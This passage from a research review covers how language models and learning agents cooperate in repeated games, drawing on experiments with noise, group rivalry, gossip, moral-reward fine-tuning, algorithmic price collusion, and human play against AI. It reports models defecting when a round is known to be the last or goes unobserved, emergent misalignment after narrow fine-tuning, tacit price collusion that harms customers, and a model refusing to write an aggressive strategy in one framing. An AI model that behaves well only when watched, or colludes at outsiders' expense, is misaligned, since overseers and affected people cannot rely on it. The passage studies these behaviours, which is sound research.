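Aggressive players usually did worse than chance, but noise often removed much of their disadvantage. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise makes deliberate defections look like accidents, so partners have less reason to retaliate.

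Noise also damaged cooperation between friendly strategies. When two of Claude's cooperative strategies played each other, they averaged 2.99 per round without noise but only 2.07 with it, less than the 2.25 that two players would earn by tossing coins. Players that ignored every defection would have averaged 2.89 despite the noise, so excessive retaliation caused most of the loss. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies did better, averaging 2.62 with noise.

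Claude's average rose to 2.51 when it planned its strategy from one of the disguised stories. The sentence about mistakes had made GPT-4 more forgiving, and the story's realistic setting may have had a similar effect on Claude by making accidental harm easier to imagine.

### Competition between groups

People often cooperate more within a group when it competes with another. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether rivalry has this effect on three small models from 2025. They ran tournaments of six identical agents under three conditions, five times each:

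- **Repeated play:** everyone played everyone else and tried to get the highest personal score.
- **Group competition:** two teams of three played only against the other team and tried to get the highest team score.
- **Both:** the same two teams played all possible matches, including those between teammates, and each agent tried to get the highest personal and team scores.

The prompt called the moves "action_a" and "action_b". Agents could leave a match early, and in the first round of each match they didn't know their partner's identity or team. Each cell gives the percentage of cooperative moves overall, then in first rounds only.

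| Model | Repeated play | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22 / 27 | 23 / 26 | 32 / 39 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21 / 29 | 13 / 29 | 43 / 43 |
| Cogito 14B | 50 / 61 | 59 / 71 | 55 / 65 |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when Tonini and Galke combined repeated play with group competition. Cogito was the exception, and it also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game.

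The change in goals could explain much of this result. An agent that wants to raise the team score counts a teammate's payoff as much as its own, so teammates no longer face a dilemma when they play each other. Only the combined condition included matches between teammates, and most of the extra cooperation came from those matches.

The goals could also explain the increase in first rounds. An agent in the combined condition had two teammates among its five possible partners, so an unknown partner had a 40% chance of being a teammate. To isolate the effect of rivalry, an experiment would have to keep the matches and goals the same and vary only whether the teams compete.

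With the same payoffs, GPT-4o mini cooperated in most of its moves, but Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated little under repeated play when the moves had neutral names. The names may have mattered, but the models, goals and opponents also differed. "The highest personal score" could also be read as beating the other players, which would encourage the envy that Axelrod warned against.

### Gossip about defectors

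Gossip lets agents punish a defector they have never met. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied gossip in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, using eight models from 2024 and 2025. The agents played a donation game in which no pair met twice, so they could never reciprocate directly. After each encounter, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Each agent aimed to maximise its own long-term payoff.

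According to an earlier draft of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, nine agents played 36 rounds, and an agent that helped lost 1 while the recipient gained 5. The prompt described the game as endless, with a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers repeated each experiment five times. As a control, the same agents played without gossip. In a separate test, one agent always defected and sent no messages. The table gives the percentage of encounters in which agents helped.

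| Model | No gossip | With gossip | Toward the permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0 | 100 | 22 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 31 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 6 |

Every model cooperated far more with gossip than without it. The first four models in the table, which Zhu and colleagues classify as reasoning models, mostly stopped helping when they knew which round would be the last, as game theory predicts for selfish players. Some of the other four kept helping. The reasoning models also tended to help more as the discount factor rose.

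Earlier sections described Q-learners that failed to use reputations after thousands of episodes, partly because they had to agree on what a label meant. Language models already share the meanings of praise and criticism. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a 1 or a 0 and didn't explain which was good, cooperation fell sharply. Even with an explanation, several models cooperated less than they did with full gossip.

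The prompts in the earlier draft's main experiments also explained two standard methods for finding an equilibrium. Without these explanations, o4-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning mode still cooperated fully, but Llama 4 and Kimi-K2 cooperated less. Some of those two models' cooperation in the main experiments therefore probably came from instructions given just before play.

The test with a permanent defector was easier than it looks because the defector stayed silent, so agents could safely refuse to help it. Only the recipient reports on a donor, so refusing a defector would normally risk a complaint. In a harder test, two defectors praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the two liars.

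### Norms that exist before training in the game

Many of these models already tended to cooperate when they started to play. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "neutral" strategies that cooperated with each other almost all the time, as their "cooperative" ones did. Willis and colleagues suspect that training the models to align with human values made them cooperative by default.

How a language model plays can depend on the story as well as the payoffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the story was about academics hiding findings from a colleague. It stopped refusing when the researchers moved the same dilemma to commercial engineering. The model evidently had a norm against betraying colleagues before the game began, but the norm applied only in some settings.

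The habits also vary between versions of a model. When the game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated in 63% of its moves and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 85%. The newest models in all these experiments date from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

The agents in the follow-up to the forum proposal use a language model, so they would already have some idea of reciprocity, which would make cooperation easier to start. Further training could still erase it, as ordinary reinforcement learning did in the experiments by Piche and colleagues. To find out what the agents learn from the game itself, a designer would have to test the model before further training, with the same partners, payoffs and match lengths and with neutral names for the moves.

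## Whether the learned behaviour carries over to new partners and settings

Partners that punish defection can deter a selfish agent from defecting. An agent has internalised cooperation if it also cooperates with a cooperative partner when it could defect without penalty. The two kinds of agent rarely behave differently in a training game where every partner retaliates, but they do when they meet someone who can't retaliate, as the agents in the forum proposal might after leaving the game.

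### Why the training reward can't separate them

Suppose two agents each play against tit-for-tat, with the standard payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9. Agent A checks before every move whether defecting would increase its total payoff, while agent B never defects on a partner that has just cooperated. Both cooperate in every round and earn a discounted payoff of 30, so training on the payoffs does not favour either agent.

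Adding safe opportunities to defect makes training on the payoffs favour A. If the partner can't see one round in ten, A defects in that round and averages 3.2 points per round, while B still earns 3. An announced last round has the same effect, since A earns 5 in it and B earns 3. A designer who wants agents like B therefore has to use such situations only for testing, or reward something other than the payoffs.

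Simple agents can also look like B because they can't detect when they could defect without retaliation. A Q-learner that remembers only the previous round has no information about which round it is in, so it will cooperate in the last one too. A more capable agent trained in the same environment might defect in that round.

### Tests that could separate them

| Situation | Deterred agent | Agent that has internalised cooperation |
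|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar partner that retaliates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Cooperative partner too weak to retaliate | Defects | Cooperates |
| Move that nobody will ever see | Defects | Cooperates |
| Known last round | Defects | Cooperates |

Pairing the agent with an unfamiliar partner helps test whether it learned more than a response to its training partners, but the partner must be unable to punish the agent for the test to show why the agent cooperates.

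In the gossip experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the reasoning models mostly stopped helping when they knew which round was the last, which suggests they had helped to avoid later consequences. Weis and colleagues suggest that training with varied partners could also make large language models cooperative, because these models already adapt to what they read. But their own agents mostly defected against fixed players that didn't resemble tit-for-tat, so agents trained this way might also defect against partners that can't retaliate.

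The results can mislead. An agent may cooperate in the last round because it didn't understand the announcement, or defect in an ordinary round because it guesses that the match is about to end. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), people played against robots they knew were using grim trigger, in matches with no fixed length. Some cooperated for a while and then defected, perhaps hoping to defect once before the match ended. A tester should therefore compare rounds that differ only in whether punishment can follow, and check separately that the agent knows the difference. It also makes sense to repeat the tests after any further learning.

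### Rewarding a moral rule

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, changed the reward. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, the small language model Garcia Segura and colleagues also used, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They showed the model the payoff table and the previous round's moves, and asked it which move would earn the highest score. They called the moves "action1" and "action2" and never named the game, to make the model less likely to recall it from training.

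Each run had 1,000 short episodes, and the results are averages over five runs. The main partner played tit-for-tat. The table shows the four rewards and what the model learned from each.

| Reward | What the model received each round | What it learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Its own payoff | To defect almost always |
| Moral rule | −3 for defecting after the partner had cooperated, otherwise 0 | To keep the rule almost always, and to cooperate in general |
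| Joint payoff | The sum of both payoffs | To cooperate with its partner |
| Game and rule | Its own payoff, minus 3 for breaking the rule | To keep the rule, while cooperating about half the time |

When trained on the game reward, the model learned to defect even though tit-for-tat retaliated against every defection. With these payoffs, a player that looks ahead does better by cooperating with tit-for-tat once its discount factor reaches one third. The model probably didn't look ahead, because the reward for each reply was that round's payoff alone, so training never connected a defection with the retaliation that followed. In the other three cases, the model learned from the moral reward.

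The rewards shaped the model's behaviour by changing the incentives within a single round. Under the joint reward, cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the partner does, so the model no longer faced a dilemma. Under the combined reward, defecting on a partner that has just cooperated gains 1 but loses 3, while defecting on one that has just defected gains 1 and loses nothing. The best response in each round is therefore tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players that start from random moves cooperate half the time on average, which fits the result.

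Tennant and colleagues also trained pairs of models against each other. The game and rule rewards had much the same effect as before, but models with the joint or combined reward defected slightly more often. In further runs, the partners moved at random, always defected or always cooperated.

### Unlearning a selfish strategy

In another experiment, models trained on the game reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. They partly unlearned defection, both against tit-for-tat and against another learning model. "Unlearning" here means that their priorities changed, without any loss of knowledge. By the end of training they cooperated less than models that had received a moral reward throughout, but the two groups played similarly in later tests.

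The experiment covers only the change from selfish to moral rewards. A designer also needs to know whether a model would stay cooperative if the rewards changed the other way, for instance if it kept learning from its own profits after release. Since 500 episodes of moral training displaced much of a selfish strategy, selfish training might undo a cooperative one just as easily.

### What carried over to other games

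Tennant and colleagues then stopped training the models and tested them in the original game and four others, listed below with the model's payoff before its partner's. The partner moved at random, so it never retaliated.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the model cooperates | Only the model defects | Both defect | Highest joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | Both cooperate |
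| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | Both cooperate |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | One defects |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | Both make the same move |
| Defective coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | Both defect |

In all of the games, the model trained on the moral rule almost never defected after its partner cooperated. It mostly defected after its partner defected. It was no longer receiving the moral reward, and the partner couldn't punish it, so by the definition above this is some evidence of internalised cooperation.

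The model trained on joint payoff did less well. It cooperated almost all the time, regardless of its partner's last move or the game's payoffs. In the defective coordination game, cooperating with a random partner produces an average joint payoff of 1 per round, while defecting produces 4. The model had learned to cooperate rather than to raise the joint payoff, because both goals called for the same action in its training game.

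The rule's success is less impressive in some of these games. In Bach or Stravinsky, "cooperating" just means choosing the outcome that is best for the model, so the rule has no moral content there. In defective coordination, the rule forbids the move that would help both players most.

### Learning the label instead of the lesson

The models failed in a more basic way when the researchers kept the original names for the moves but swapped their meanings. The selfish model kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperating, so it looked highly moral, while the morally trained models looked worse than before. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect, although the models handled most smaller changes to the order.

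The tests in other games used new names, "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting. But cooperation still had the lower number and came first in the table, so a model could have done well by choosing the earlier option. The model trained on the rule must have learned something more, because it responded to its partner's last move. But it could have done that by matching the position of its partner's move in the list, without having learned how the moves affect the partner.

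The wording of the game also affected the models' choices. They played much as before when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences. When the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma without giving payoffs, or asked whether to clean the house with a flatmate or leave the work to them, their choices became more random. The models with moral training still leaned toward cooperation, and the selfish model toward defection.

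The effect of training is also hard to measure, because the original model rarely gave a valid answer to the structured prompt. Asking it to follow a moral value didn't help. A larger model that can already play the game would make a better baseline.

### Tasks that are not games

There is little direct evidence on whether training in social dilemmas changes a model's behaviour in unrelated tasks. Tennant and colleagues tried three prompts without payoffs. When the prompt mentioned a game, most models answered with one of the action names more than 80% of the time. When it also gave the other player's last move, they tended to respond as they had in training. The selfish model chose "action4" after the other player's "action3" more often than chance, although the prompt did not explain what either name meant. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have transferred a value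 or merely the order of the options.

Research on other kinds of fine-tuning shows that narrow training can have broad effects. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on trivia or code made the models sharply more harmful, and that further fine-tuning partly or fully reversed this. The size of the effect varied with the subject of the training data and possibly with model size.

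The effects of training on a dilemma could spread to other tasks in the same way, but the reward would determine whether the model became more cooperative or more selfish. A model that learns to defect for points might become more selfish elsewhere, so a failed attempt to teach cooperation could do harm. To test this, researchers would need to give the same model ordinary tasks before and after the training, without game-like features such as an opponent, a score or numbered actions.

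### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

Even if cooperation carries over perfectly, it may harm people outside the game, as it did when Compte's sellers raised their prices. Suppose two agents play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and each act of cooperation takes 2.5 points from a bystander. When both agents cooperate, they gain 4 points in total and the bystander loses 5. The agents' rewards don't include that loss, so they will learn to cooperate just as they would if nobody were harmed.

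Competing sellers who keep prices high are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.95. Each chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period. The learners couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. Their strategies typically took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle.

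On a scale where 0% is competitive profits and 100% is monopoly profits, the sellers reached between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning and exploration settings. In a representative setting, two sellers reached 85%, three 64% and four 56%.

High prices alone don't prove that the sellers deterred each other, since they might have failed to learn that a lower price would pay. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other seller responded with a cut of about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods, and the sellers never learned the permanent retaliation of grim trigger. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average, and price cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

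The researchers also trained sellers with a discount factor of 0.35, which gave them little reason to avoid future punishment. The profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 points of that could have come from rounding to the nearest available price. Sellers without memory, which couldn't punish, also gained little. The same comparison would help in any experiment on learned cooperation, because if agents still cooperate after training without memory or any weight on future rewards, deterrence can't be the reason.

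These sellers would do well on the first section's tests of emergence and persistence, although their cooperation means higher prices for customers. They start from random prices, learn to retaliate and forgive, and in 92% of sessions return to their usual prices from any starting point.

The moral rewards that Tennant and colleagues used would not protect customers either. Rewarding sellers for their joint payoff would push them toward the monopoly price, and a rule against defecting on a cooperator would forbid them from undercutting a rival that keeps its price high. To protect customers, the reward would have to include their losses, or the rule would have to specify whom agents may cooperate with and at whose expense.

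### Evidence from German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the stations' margins changed. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Stations might adopt the software for reasons that also affect their margins, so the researchers used adoption by the brand's headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

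Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. In an earlier working paper, Assad estimated that margins rose 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted it, and found no change where only one did.

The pattern suggests weaker competition, because software that was simply better at judging demand should also have helped stations without competitors. But the study infers adoption from prices and doesn't observe the algorithms' strategies, so it can't establish that the algorithms punished price cuts as the simulated sellers did.

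### How people treat a cooperative program

After training, agents will also interact with people, who may not return their cooperation. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, compared how people played the prisoner's dilemma with other people and with an artificial agent acting on a person's behalf. In single games, the type of partner made no difference. In repeated games of fixed length, people were less likely to cooperate with the artificial agent.

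Participants also reported what they expected their partner to do. When they expected cooperation, they were more likely to defect on an artificial agent than on a human. They were taking advantage of the cooperation they expected, so distrust can't explain this behaviour. A reputation for cooperating could therefore make an artificial agent more likely to be exploited.

In 2025, Deroy and co-authors reported that participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with people in two economic games, while participants in Japan treated both alike.

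Conversation may also change how people behave. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, or with each other. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and each match had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. People cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to it, 84% when they could chat before each match, and 85% when they could chat before every round. People who chatted with a human before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the model, but this gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three of the seven matches.

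These results don't contradict *Exploiting the machine*. Anwar and Georgalos had no group of people playing each other without chat, so we can't tell from the 49% whether people cooperated less because their partner was a machine. Their matches also had no known last round, which removes one obvious opportunity for exploitation.

The model played much like tit-for-tat. It opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten matches, rarely defected first, and punished defections for longer than people did. When cooperation broke down, a person had almost always defected first. An agent that cooperates unconditionally, like the one Tennant and colleagues trained on joint payoff, would not have retaliated.

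People carried out only about half of their threats to punish a defection. That would still deter a selfish agent if the punishment lasted, because with these payoffs cooperation is the better choice if even about one betrayal in seven leads to permanent defection. But 40% of the people who chatted with the model before every round appeared to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 15% of those who chatted with a human. There were too few defections to be sure how these people would have responded to one. If they would have kept cooperating, only an agent that had internalised cooperation would have been safe for them to play with.
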